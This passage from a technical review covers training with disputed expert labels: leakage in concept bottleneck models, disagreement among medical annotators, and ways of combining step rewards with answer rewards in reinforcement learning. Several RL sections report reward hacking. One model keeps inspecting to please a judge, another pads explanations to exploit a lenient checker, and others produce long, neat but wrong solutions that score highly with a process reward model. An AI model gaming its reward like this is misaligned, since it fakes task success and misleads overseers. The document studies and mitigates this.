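Most of these experiments used independent training. Joint training preserved answer accuracy much better on the animal dataset, where it fell only from 88.8% to 81.7% with 40% noise. But the accuracy of the joint model's feature predictions fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, while independent training kept it at 75.3%. The joint model kept its answers accurate by largely abandoning accurate feature prediction. Someone who wants only the diagnosis may accept that, but it makes the model's features useless as an explanation.

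Random flips differ from expert disagreement, which makes some of these results too pessimistic and others too optimistic. A flip is as likely to hit an obviously black wing as a doubtful one, whereas experts mostly disagree about borderline cases. Random flips can also fill a dataset with rare features that are plainly absent, which experts would rarely do. However, errors from a dermatologist's low threshold don't average out over many images as random flips do. If one dermatologist labels all the images, f can adapt to that threshold, and the feature may still predict the disease well. Mixing dermatologists with different thresholds is worse, because the same appearance gets different labels depending on who saw it. Park and colleagues also tried flips within groups of related features, such as wing colours, with broadly similar results, but those errors were still random from image to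 image.

### What the bird labels record

The "clean" labels in these bird experiments are questionable. Each photograph had labels from one crowd worker. Because those labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote across each species, so if most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–feature pairs. The voted labels often include features that are not visible in the photograph, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden. The original labels also contain mistakes.

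Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original feature labels without the images. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. Image models may detect subtle differences that yes-or-no labels miss, so 37.5% is not a strict limit. But the voted labels also offer a shortcut, because they are the same for every image of a species. A model that recognises the species in any way can predict all of them perfectly. When the researchers trained a model that scores each feature from a small patch of the image, it often used the bird's head to predict features of the body, wings and tail.

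Flipping voted labels therefore damages what is nearly a code for the species, and such a code may be more fragile than a description of what is visible. The audit is also a reason for caution about using the diagnosis to clean medical labels. Giving every melanoma the features that most melanomas have would make the labels perfectly consistent, but they would contain no information beyond the diagnosis.

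### Hidden information about the answer

A bottleneck model can also be accurate because of leakage, which occurs when its feature scores carry information that the feature labels do not contain. Suppose a model gives a lesion a score of 0.81 for irregular globules if the lesion looks like melanoma and 0.80 if it does not. Both scores mean "present" to a dermatologist, but f can predict the diagnosis from the second decimal place. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates leakage with artificial data in which the true feature labels do not help predict the answer, but the continuous scores still preserve some of the input's structure, which f can use.

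Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms using mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With C_i as the true label of feature i, Ĉ_i as the model's representation of it and Y as the answer, task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Leakage between features occurs when Ĉ_i contains more information about another feature than C_i does.

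In the audit of the bird labels, for example, Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept embedding model, which represents each feature internally by a list of numbers and shows users a single score. With the original labels for each photograph, the model identified 67.5% of species. A simple classifier that saw only the displayed scores managed 52.2%, and one that saw the scores rounded to yes or no managed 38.8%, close to what the labels supported. With the voted labels, however, rounding made almost no difference, because even a list of yes-or-no features identifies the species.

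Training on the answer adds to leakage. For the model that scores small patches, adding a loss on the answer raised the accuracy of a classifier using only its feature scores from 43% to 55%. It also lowered the accuracy of the features themselves from 90.4% to 70.6%. Lowering λ to protect a model from disputed labels carries the same risk.

Many researchers want to eliminate leakage because correcting one feature may have unpredictable effects if its score also encodes something else. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of features is incomplete, as it usually is. A model without scales among its features will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information another way. The proposed solution is to train the model to answer correctly even after someone replaces all its feature predictions with true values. This defence of leakage is reasonable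 if the features remain accurate, but when the labels are disputed, leakage can also hide that they contributed nothing.

Shuffling the feature labels is a direct way to check for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after randomly reassigning each image's feature labels to another image. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its diagnosis, so if the answers remain accurate, the model is getting its information some other way. One model in that study leaked strongly because its answer predictor inferred the class from continuous feature scores.

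A low numerical leakage score does not show that a model's features determine its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one model's feature predictions carried almost no extra information about the answer (0.002, compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck). That model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its features.

### Side paths and separate weights

Developers can also let information about the image reach the answer openly, by giving f some unlabelled values computed from the image alongside the features. The model can then use what the experts' list leaves out and rely less on a feature with poor labels. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a feature may then no longer change the answer as expected, because the unlabelled values may already reflect the same feature.

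A simpler option is to drop the bottleneck and predict the features only as an extra task. The feature labels then influence what the model learns from images, but errors in its feature predictions do not affect the answer. This gave the lowest error on birds and nearly matched the best bottleneck on knees. It is the safer way to use disputed labels if nobody needs to inspect or correct the features.

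Individual weights w_j can reduce the influence of the least reliable features. Koh and colleagues in effect gave eight of 18 knee features a weight of zero, because nearly all the X-rays lacked them and including them made the grades less accurate. But reliability alone is a poor guide to setting weights. In the bird experiments, the features most affected by noise also mattered most for the answer, so reducing their weights would have discarded useful information as well as errors. It makes more sense to collect extra ratings for such features and reserve low weights for disputed features that predict little.

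Experts can also correct the model while it is in use. With 20% of labels flipped, Park and colleagues raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2% by correcting the five features the model was least certain about in each image. Correcting five random features raised it only to 56.2%. The corrections came from the voted species labels and were always right by the study's own standard, which would not be possible with disputed medical features.

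### Training on the spread of opinions

A model can also learn how much experts disagree. LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019), in *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, built X-Caps, which describes lung nodules on CT scans by six features and predicts how likely each is to be malignant. At least three radiologists had scored each nodule from 1 to 5. For malignancy, the training target is a bell curve with the mean and variance of their scores. Scores of 2, 4 and 5 give a wider curve than scores of 2, 2 and 3, so training penalises the model for being too certain when the radiologists disagree.

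Training on these curves gave an accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 83.1% for predicting the mean score. LaLonde and colleagues used soft targets only for malignancy. For the features, they used mean scores and left every w_j at 1 without tuning.

The malignancy labels are the radiologists' own ratings, not biopsy results. The experiment therefore shows that information about disagreement helps predict radiologists' opinions, which may not mean that it helps detect cancer. The test was also lenient. It left out nodules with a mean score of 3 and accepted any prediction within one point, so a model could score perfectly by giving a 2 to every nodule the radiologists considered benign and a 4 to the rest.

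Accurate feature scores do not guarantee that the people who see them will make better decisions. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed six radiologists 36 predictions, half of them wrong, from a similar model trained on the same collection of scans. Seeing feature scores with example images improved the radiologists' judgements when the prediction was right but worsened them when it was wrong, and tended to raise their confidence in wrong predictions. The study was small, and the radiologists saw only one slice of each scan, which may have made them easier to persuade.

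*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with conflicting expert explanations. Pathologists assign Gleason patterns from 3 to 5 by how much of the normal gland structure the tumour has lost. The study involved 54 pathologists and 1,015 tissue images. Three pathologists per image outlined areas and chose an explanation for each, such as "poorly formed glands". They often disagreed, so the researchers gave each pixel a soft label. The model, GleasonXAI, predicts the explanations, and a fixed table assigns each one to a Gleason pattern. Training therefore puts all the weight on the features, without a separate label for the Gleason pattern.

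Training on explanations did not worsen the model's predictions of Gleason patterns, which had a Dice score of 0.713, compared with 0.691 for a model trained on the patterns directly. Soft labels were essential when training on explanations. With cross-entropy loss for both, the average Dice score across patterns was 0.625 for soft labels and 0.168 for majority votes. Voting left 13.6% of the tissue pixels without a winning label and removed most labels for rare explanations. Soft labels had no great advantage when training on Gleason patterns, about which the pathologists agreed more.

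Even with soft labels, GleasonXAI handled the rarest explanations poorly. It never ranked comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells inside the tumour, as the most likely explanation, even though it is an important sign of risk. For this and the other most disputed explanations, about 90% of the marked pixels came from a single pathologist. The model gave these explanations some probability, but a display of only the top explanation would hide it. When the model chose the wrong explanation, it usually chose one from the right Gleason pattern, so its mistakes affected the grade less than the explanation.

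The pathologists could see an existing Gleason score while they annotated, which probably made their explanations fit the grade better than independent ones would have. The test also used pathologists' annotations as its standard, so a model could match the annotations perfectly and still share the pathologists' mistakes about which tumours will spread.

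## Combining step and answer rewards in reinforcement learning

A wrong label in a supervised dataset stays fixed as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, however, the scorer judges steps that the model writes, so training can lead the model towards steps the scorer overrates. How much reward the model can gain this way depends on how developers combine the step scores with the answer reward.

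### A fixed weighted sum

The most direct method standardises the two signals separately within a group of rollouts and adds them. Step t of rollout i gets the advantage

A_i,t = A_answer,i + λ A_step,i,t

with the same λ throughout training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model that edits film trailers. Its tasks were to choose shots, put them in order, trim them, or add sound and transitions. A language model judged each of the model's turns three times, and training compared the average with the scores for the same turn number in other rollouts. λ was 0.5.

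A step weight of 0.5 lets step scores outweigh the answer reward. Suppose one rollout in four succeeds, so the failed ones have an answer advantage of −0.58. A turn in a failed rollout that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average gets a combined advantage of −0.58 + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.17, so training makes it more likely. If the turn was good, this is the intended effect. But training can also reinforce a habit that the judge scores highly, even when that habit is why the rollouts fail.

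The table shows scores on films the model had not seen in training. The last row is for a weight that falls to zero partway through.

| Training | Choosing shots | Ordering shots | Trimming shots | Sound and transitions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Answers only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| λ fixed at 0.5 | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
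| λ falling from 0.5 to 0 | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 of 50, while the outcome reward fell. The judge gave higher scores for careful inspection, and the model learned to keep inspecting. It made 166 tool calls per task and hit a budget limit in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 52 calls and 0.3% after training on answers only. Its score for choosing shots fell well below the untrained model's, to almost exactly the score for selecting every shot (0.478).

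Step scores did help with sound and transitions. The untrained model took 87 turns on average on these tasks, and the judge rated 36% of those turns as bad, compared with 9–12% on the other tasks. Step scores therefore had more to correct. However, this is the only task type where language models alone scored the finished product. Different models judged the turns and the results, but they came from the same family, so part of the gain may reflect preferences they share.

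### Training against a flawed step checker

The trailer experiment cannot separate harm caused by the judge's mistakes from harm caused by weighting good judgements too heavily, because nobody knows the right score for each turn of an editing session. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a task where a program can calculate the right score. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action, citing some of ten features, such as the user's role. The program works out which features the decision depended on. The score rises with the share of cited features that mattered and with the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cited. It falls if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision.

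The researchers degraded this checker in seven ways and trained the model against each version for 150 updates. They also recorded the exact score, which was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Checker used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
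| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Does not penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

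With the last two checkers, citing more features never lowers the score, so the model padded its explanations. By the end of the two runs in the last row, it cited an average of 7.5 and 8.6 of the ten features. On new cases in the first of these runs, it scored 0.940 with the flawed checker, while its exact score was 0.667.

The checker that scored only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every rollout stated the right decision, so all rollouts in a group earned the same reward and 137 of the 150 updates carried no signal. When it was frequent enough, random misreading did as much damage as the checkers that encouraged padding. At a misreading rate of 15% per feature, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature.

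Several checkers gave wrong scores but did little harm, because training of this kind mostly depends on which rollouts score higher than others. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure a checker by its selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This was 0.208 for the checker in the last row and 0.030 for one that could not tell related features apart. The loss in exact score compared with exact training was roughly

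loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of updates that carried any signal. β was about 1.8 for checkers that scored too generously on average and 0.8 for those that scored too strictly. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the predicted loss is 0.18 for a generous checker and 0.08 for a strict one.

These numbers should not be applied to other setups. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, the checker that tested only whether the cited features settled the decision again did harm in all ten runs. However, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. β was again higher for generous checkers, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). Five attempts to explain the smaller losses failed.

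Lenient grading does the most harm when a model can exploit it. The researchers cite an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which randomly rejecting right answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones. A model can exploit a checker that always ignores padding, but random acceptance gives it no pattern to follow.

The injected errors resemble two causes of expert disagreement. Annotators' slips would weaken the signal, as random misreading does. A shared lenient standard, such as always accepting unnecessary steps, would act like the checkers that led to padding. But neither experiment used human raters. A direct test would have groups of experts with different levels of agreement label the same steps, train a PRM on each group's labels, and then run the same reinforcement learning with each PRM.

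### A weight that falls to zero

Zhao and colleagues also tried changing the weight λ during training. They held it at 0.5 until update 20, lowered it along a cubic curve to zero by update 30, and kept it there. From then on, only the outcome reward counted, so the model could no longer increase its reward by getting high scores from the judge of individual turns.

This removed most of the damage. The model hit a budget limit in 6.2% of rollouts instead of 44.1%, and some useful behaviors remained. It looked at 130 video frames per task, compared with 84 after training on answers only, and it wrote longer reasoning. It scored 0.293 on sound and transitions, compared with 0.201.

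On the other three task types, the average was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for answers only. The whole difference comes from ordering shots, which had only 15 test tasks; the scores for choosing and trimming shots were slightly lower. Each score averages four evaluations of one trained model, so a difference this small could easily disappear in another training run. The experiment gives little reason to use step scores for these tasks, where a program checks at least part of the result.

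Hindsight also made the schedule easier to choose, because Zhao and colleagues set the decay between updates 20 and 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A developer without such a run would have to watch both rewards and reduce λ when they start to diverge, which is possible only if the outcome reward is frequent enough to show a trend.

Lowering the weight during training suits step scores that help a model discover how to reach right answers. It does not suit requirements that the answer check does not cover, such as asking about allergies, because later training on outcomes alone can gradually undo what the model learned. The model kept its habits in the trailer experiment, but only 20 updates followed the decay, and looking at more frames may itself have improved the results.

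### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* replaces the weight with a rule. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores. If every answer is wrong, training uses the PRM's step scores instead. If every answer is right, the rewards produce no update.

When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts gives no answer signal is

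p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all rollouts are right, and the second is the chance that all are wrong. Training relies on the PRM in the second case. With eight rollouts and p = 0.5, the total is under 1%. At p = 0.2 it is 17%, and at p = 0.01 it is 92%. The PRM therefore has the most influence on the problems the model most often gets wrong.

For a group with only wrong answers, Agrawal and colleagues add up the PRM's scores r from each step to the end of the solution:

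c_i,j = r_i,j + r_i,j+1 + … + r_i,S

where S is the number of steps in rollout i. They then subtract the average of all these sums in the group and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose a group has just two rollouts, one of which goes wrong at step 3 and the other at step 2:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A: PRM scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rollout A: sums | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
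| Rollout A: advantages | +1.70 | +0.27 | −1.01 |
| Rollout B: PRM scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rollout B: sums | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rollout B: advantages | +0.74 | −0.69 | −1.01 |

Training strengthens A's second step and weakens B's, although both solutions failed. Ordinary GRPO would have learned nothing from this pair.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also tried using the product of a solution's step scores as a single reward in place of the answer check. Averaged over six mathematics tests, accuracy was:

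| How training uses the PRM | On every group | Only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Training on answers alone reached 24.8% with ordinary GRPO and 26.6% with Dr. GRPO, a modified version. The gate clearly matters more than how the PRM's scores are converted into advantages, since without it both ways of using the PRM were worse than using no PRM. With the gate, the gain over ordinary GRPO was 3.0 percentage points, about two thirds of it from a single test, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. In another comparison, the researchers added the answer reward to the step rewards for every group and varied its weight. No weight gave a consistent improvement, and larger weights sometimes reduced accuracy.

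When all the answers in a group are wrong, the model can still learn to get high scores from the PRM without reasoning well. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this on hard problems by scoring solutions with a second PRM that was not used in training. When the training PRM's score for the whole solution replaced the answer reward, solutions averaged 0.51 on that PRM but only 0.03 on the second. The typical hacked solution was long, neatly structured and wrong. With *VeriGate*, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14, so more of the improvement carried over to the second PRM. Even so, under 2% of the answers were right with either method.

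The researchers also prove that adding a constant to all the sums c in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. However, the advantages can change if the PRM scores every step too high by the same amount. Adding 0.1 to each step score raises the sum by 0.3 when three steps remain but by 0.1 at the last step. If every step of every three-step rollout scored 0.9, the first steps would get an advantage of +1.22 and the last ones −1.22, despite their identical scores. Longer solutions would also get larger sums. The version in *DeepSeekMath* avoids this problem by standardising the step scores before adding them up.

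The gate protects reliable answer checks from disputed labels, but it applies those labels at full strength in groups with no right answer, where they are probably worst. Experts agreed least about errors in olympiad-level solutions, and Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness much less well on difficult problem sets than on MATH. The gate also does nothing about right answers with flawed reasoning, because it excludes PRM scores from any group that contains a right answer.

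### Filtering rollouts instead of rewarding steps

Ye and colleagues use step scores to decide which rollouts to learn from. Their method, PROF, works as follows:

1. Sample n rollouts for a problem and check the answers.
2. Average the PRM's step scores for each rollout, with a penalty for solutions that have only one step or a very large number.
3. Decide how many right and wrong rollouts to keep, so that m remain and the two groups are as equal in size as possible.
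4. Keep the right rollouts with the highest averages. Choose the wrong ones at random, or keep those with the lowest averages.
5. Train on the remaining rollouts using only the answer reward.

Suppose n is 8, m is 4, and six rollouts are correct. The filter keeps the two correct rollouts with the best step scores and both wrong ones. The other four correct rollouts have no effect on training, so any that reached the answer by luck are not reinforced. A wrong answer never gets a positive advantage, however highly the PRM scores its steps.

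The researchers compared this with a blended reward, which adds 0.8 times the average step score to the answer reward. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Answers only | Blended reward | Filter, wrong rollouts chosen at random | Filter, both groups ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
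| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Under the blended reward, solutions grew longer as the model added repetitive steps, which raised the average step score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.70. Adding six harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raises it to 0.85 without fixing the error in the fourth step.

This happened even though a correct answer was always worth more than a wrong one. With step scores between 0 and 1, the blend can add at most 0.8, which is less than the difference between a correct and a wrong answer. Keeping λ below that difference is therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking. Much of the padding probably comes from groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, where a smaller λ does not weaken the step scores.

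The blended reward was most harmful to the Llama model, whose solutions differ from the Qwen solutions the PRM learned from. For that model, ranking solutions in both the correct and incorrect groups also did worse than training on answers alone, but ranking only the correct ones still helped. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a smaller, weaker PRM, the two versions of the filter still reached 51.0% and 50.5%, compared with 47.5% for the blend. Changing the PRM comes closer to varying the quality of step labels than most experiments do, although the two PRMs also differ in size and training data.

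The filter requires generating more samples than the model trains on, but it did better than answer-only training with the same amount of compute. Ranking right and wrong rollouts separately was essential. When Ye and colleagues ranked them together, the filter removed too many wrong ones, probably because a wrong solution often contains several sound steps that raise its average score.

The filter's effect on flawed reasoning is more modest. In the sample from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, dropping the half of the right solutions with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. This lowered the share of right solutions with flawed reasoning from 26% to about 18%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged flawed reasoning in 6% of right answers after training with the filter and 8% after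 training with ordinary GRPO.

The filter is weakest when right answers are rare. If only one of eight rollouts is right, balancing the groups means keeping it, even if the PRM gives its reasoning the lowest score. Lucky answers to hard problems therefore still earn full reward. The filter also doesn't help when every answer is wrong, because the remaining rollouts all have the same reward.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

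Potential-based shaping protects the answer reward by construction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that developers can add a certain kind of step reward without changing which policy is best. Let a state s be the solution so far, and let Φ(s), the potential, be any score for it, such as a PRM's estimate that the solution will succeed. A step that leads from s to s′ earns the extra reward

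F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count less. With γ = 1, each step earns the amount by which it raises the score, or loses the amount by which it lowers it. Over N steps, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel. The first score, Φ(s_0), is the score of the problem before the model has written anything, so it is the same for every solution. If developers also set the score of every finished solution to zero, all solutions to a problem lose the same amount of reward, and their ranking by total reward doesn't change, however wrong Φ is.

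Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* why the final potential has to be zero. In his example, one action ends the task with a reward of 100 and another ends it with no reward. If their end states have potentials of 10 and 1,000, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the action that earns nothing gets the higher shaped reward.

The same cancellation means that shaping cannot correct right answers reached by bad reasoning. Take two three-step solutions, both with the right answer, and a PRM that correctly recognises that only one of them is sound:

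| | Sound solution | Lucky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After step 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After step 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| At the end | 0 | 0 |
| Extra reward for each step | +0.3, +0.1, −0.9 | −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Total extra reward | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total with 1 for the right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shaping that prevents a bad process reward model (PRM) from changing the best policy also prevents a good one from improving it. Two solutions that earned the full reward before shaping still earn equal rewards afterwards, even if the PRM scores one's steps higher. For the same reason, shaping cannot enforce a safety requirement that the answer check ignores.

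Shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which gives each rollout a single advantage, because subtracting the group average removes the constant that shaping adds. It can help only when training credits each step with the rewards that follow. From any step onwards, the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential just before that step, so the lucky solution's second step gets a credit of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the sound solution's second step gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The potential acts as an expectation, and a step gets more credit when the answer turns out better than expected. This can speed up learning, but it gives a lucky step more credit than a sound step that was expected to work.

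Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action, shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential Φ to the initial estimates. Φ is then a first guess that experience gradually corrects. A bad guess can still slow learning, and since training a language model stops long before it finds the best policy, a poor Φ could make the final model worse in practice.

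Some recent work uses the formula without the condition on the final state. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as the potential and sets it to zero for the question alone. The extra rewards then add up to the score of the finished response. This total can favour the better reasoned of two solutions with the same answer, or the worse reasoned one if the scorer is mistaken. By Grześ's analysis, the general guarantee no longer applies.

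Ng and colleagues also proved that any step reward of a different form can change the best policy in some tasks, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, make such assumptions. They reward a robot for actions that were more common in earlier successes than in earlier failures:

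reward = answer reward + λ × log(frequency in successes / frequency in failures)

with a limit on the size of the logarithm. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, a policy that maximises this sum also maximises success, for any positive λ. In simulations with a large pretrained robot model, the step reward made training about twice as fast.

The method needs no expert labels, so it avoids disagreements over them. But it is harder to apply to language models, because their solutions share no states after they diverge. A trained classifier can generalise to new situations, and Tsao and colleagues use one for robots, but their proof covers only exact counts. The method also counts lucky successes as successes, so it too fails to correct flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer.

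### Clinical criteria as step rewards

Developers who want a model to reason properly, even when that doesn't change its answers, need a step reward that can change which policy is best. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such a reward in *FaithMed* to train models that answer medical questions with a search tool. They worked with clinicians to write criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and reviewing the decision. A language model judged each step only on the criteria that applied to it. The first step, for example, had to formulate the question but not appraise evidence, because the model hadn't found any yet.

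An automatic procedure reduced 26 initial criteria to 15 by merging those that overlapped, rewriting those that rarely applied, and removing those that solutions met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. A medical expert then made final edits. Removing criteria that almost all or almost no solutions meet is reasonable for a signal that compares rollouts, but it could remove a safety check that models rarely fail, unless the expert restores it.

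The advantages have the same form as in the trailer experiment, but λ is only 0.05. If one of eight rollouts is right, each failed rollout has an answer advantage of −0.38. A step in a failed rollout would have to score 7.6 standard deviations above comparable steps to have a positive advantage, which is practically impossible. So when a group has both right and wrong answers, the answer determines whether training strengthens a rollout, and the clinical criteria only adjust the size of the effect. When the answers are all right or all wrong, the criteria provide the only signal, but λ still keeps that signal small.

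The table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests. Some models first learned from worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Answers only | Answers and one process score per rollout | Answers and step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 41.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| 1.7 billion, after worked solutions | 46.0% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% |
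| 4 billion, after worked solutions | 57.4% | 57.1% | 59.5% |

Step scores helped in every row, while a single process score for the whole rollout had little effect or made results worse. A whole-rollout score can reward a poor search because the model later appraised the evidence well. Step scores helped much less for models that had already seen worked solutions, so the criteria may partly provide basic guidance that examples can also give. For the 4-billion-parameter model without worked solutions, more than half of the gain came from one test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Its accuracy on another test, which covered health questions, fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

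The models also met more of the criteria after training. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.2 to 53.9 for finding evidence and from 26.1 to 48.5 for appraising it. Because training rewarded these criteria, the models may have improved partly by learning what satisfies a judge, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may meet the criteria and still make unsupported claims. More generally, rewarding the reasoning a model displays can make that reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer.

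Clinicians shaped the criteria, but a language model applied them during training. The results therefore support adding a small amount of step reward based on agreed clinical standards. They don't show how much of the gain would remain if the step scores came from physicians who applied those standards differently.

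## Calculating a step weight from agreement, bias and the amount of outcome data

The experiments above used step weights between 0.01 and 1. For a new task, developers can calculate a starting weight from how noisy and biased the step labels are and how much information the checked answers already provide.

### The formula

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a certain kind of step helps, such as checking a calculation by a second method. Comparing the final answers of solutions with and without the step gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, with variance v_o. Experts' ratings of the step give another estimate, with variance v_s and bias b, which is the error that would remain after averaging any number of ratings. If the two estimates are independent and the step-based one gets a share w of the weight, the expected squared error is

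w²(v_s + b²) + (1 − w)² v_o

This is lowest at

w* = v_o / (v_o + v_s + b²)

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version that allows for correlation between the estimates. One of its applications is combining a small randomised trial with a larger observational study that may be biased, which is much the same problem.

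One can account for rater agreement, κ, by setting v_s = v_clean/κ, where v_clean is the variance with the same number of error-free labels. This assumes balanced yes-or-no labels and equally accurate raters who make random, independent mistakes. The table uses v_clean = 0.1.

| Step labels | Step share w*, few outcomes (v_o = 1) | Step share w*, many outcomes (v_o = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.69, no bias | 0.87 | 0.41 |
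| κ = 0.20, no bias | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| κ = 0.69, b² = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| κ = 0.20, b² = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The combined objective gives the answer a weight of 1, so the step weight corresponding to w* is λ = w*/(1 − w*) = v_o/(v_s + b²), provided both signals are on the same scale. For unbiased labels with a κ of 0.20, λ is 2 with few outcomes and 0.2 with many.

Low agreement reduces the weight, but not to zero. With few outcomes, the share falls only from 0.87 to 0.67 when κ drops from 0.69 to 0.20, and it would still be a third at a κ of 0.05. Bias can matter more than agreement. Labels with a κ of 0.69 and a squared bias of 0.5 should get less weight than unbiased labels with a κ of 0.20.

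The weight should also fall as outcome data accumulate. If the developer collects ten times as many of both kinds of label, unbiased step labels keep their share, because both variances shrink by the same factor. But the share of step labels with a κ of 0.20 and a squared bias of 0.5 falls from 0.50 to 0.15.

Adding raters reduces v_s but does not reduce a bias they share. In the last row of the table, an unlimited number of raters would raise the share only from 0.50 to 0.67 when there are few outcomes. Language models used as judges share many of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a finding that nine leading models together provide about two effective votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, that would imply a correlation of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent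 judges.

### When the bias is unknown

In practice nobody knows the bias b. The obvious estimate is the difference between the step-based and answer-based results, but its variance is v_o + v_s, so b is at least as hard to estimate as the original quantity. Oberst and colleagues point out that no way of combining the two results can beat the unbiased estimate at every possible value of b.

A simulation tested the formula with the squared difference between the two estimates in place of b², and with the same standard error for both. Combining the estimates helped when the bias was below about two standard errors. It did the most harm at roughly three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. When the bias was larger, the estimates clearly conflicted, and the formula gave the biased one little weight.

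If the best weight for the step labels is uncertain, it is safer to set the weight, w, too low than too high. The squared error is a parabola in w, so it is the same at twice the best weight as at w = 0, where the step labels are ignored. Any weight between those two values reduces the error, and any larger weight increases it. Half the best weight still gets 75% of the possible improvement.

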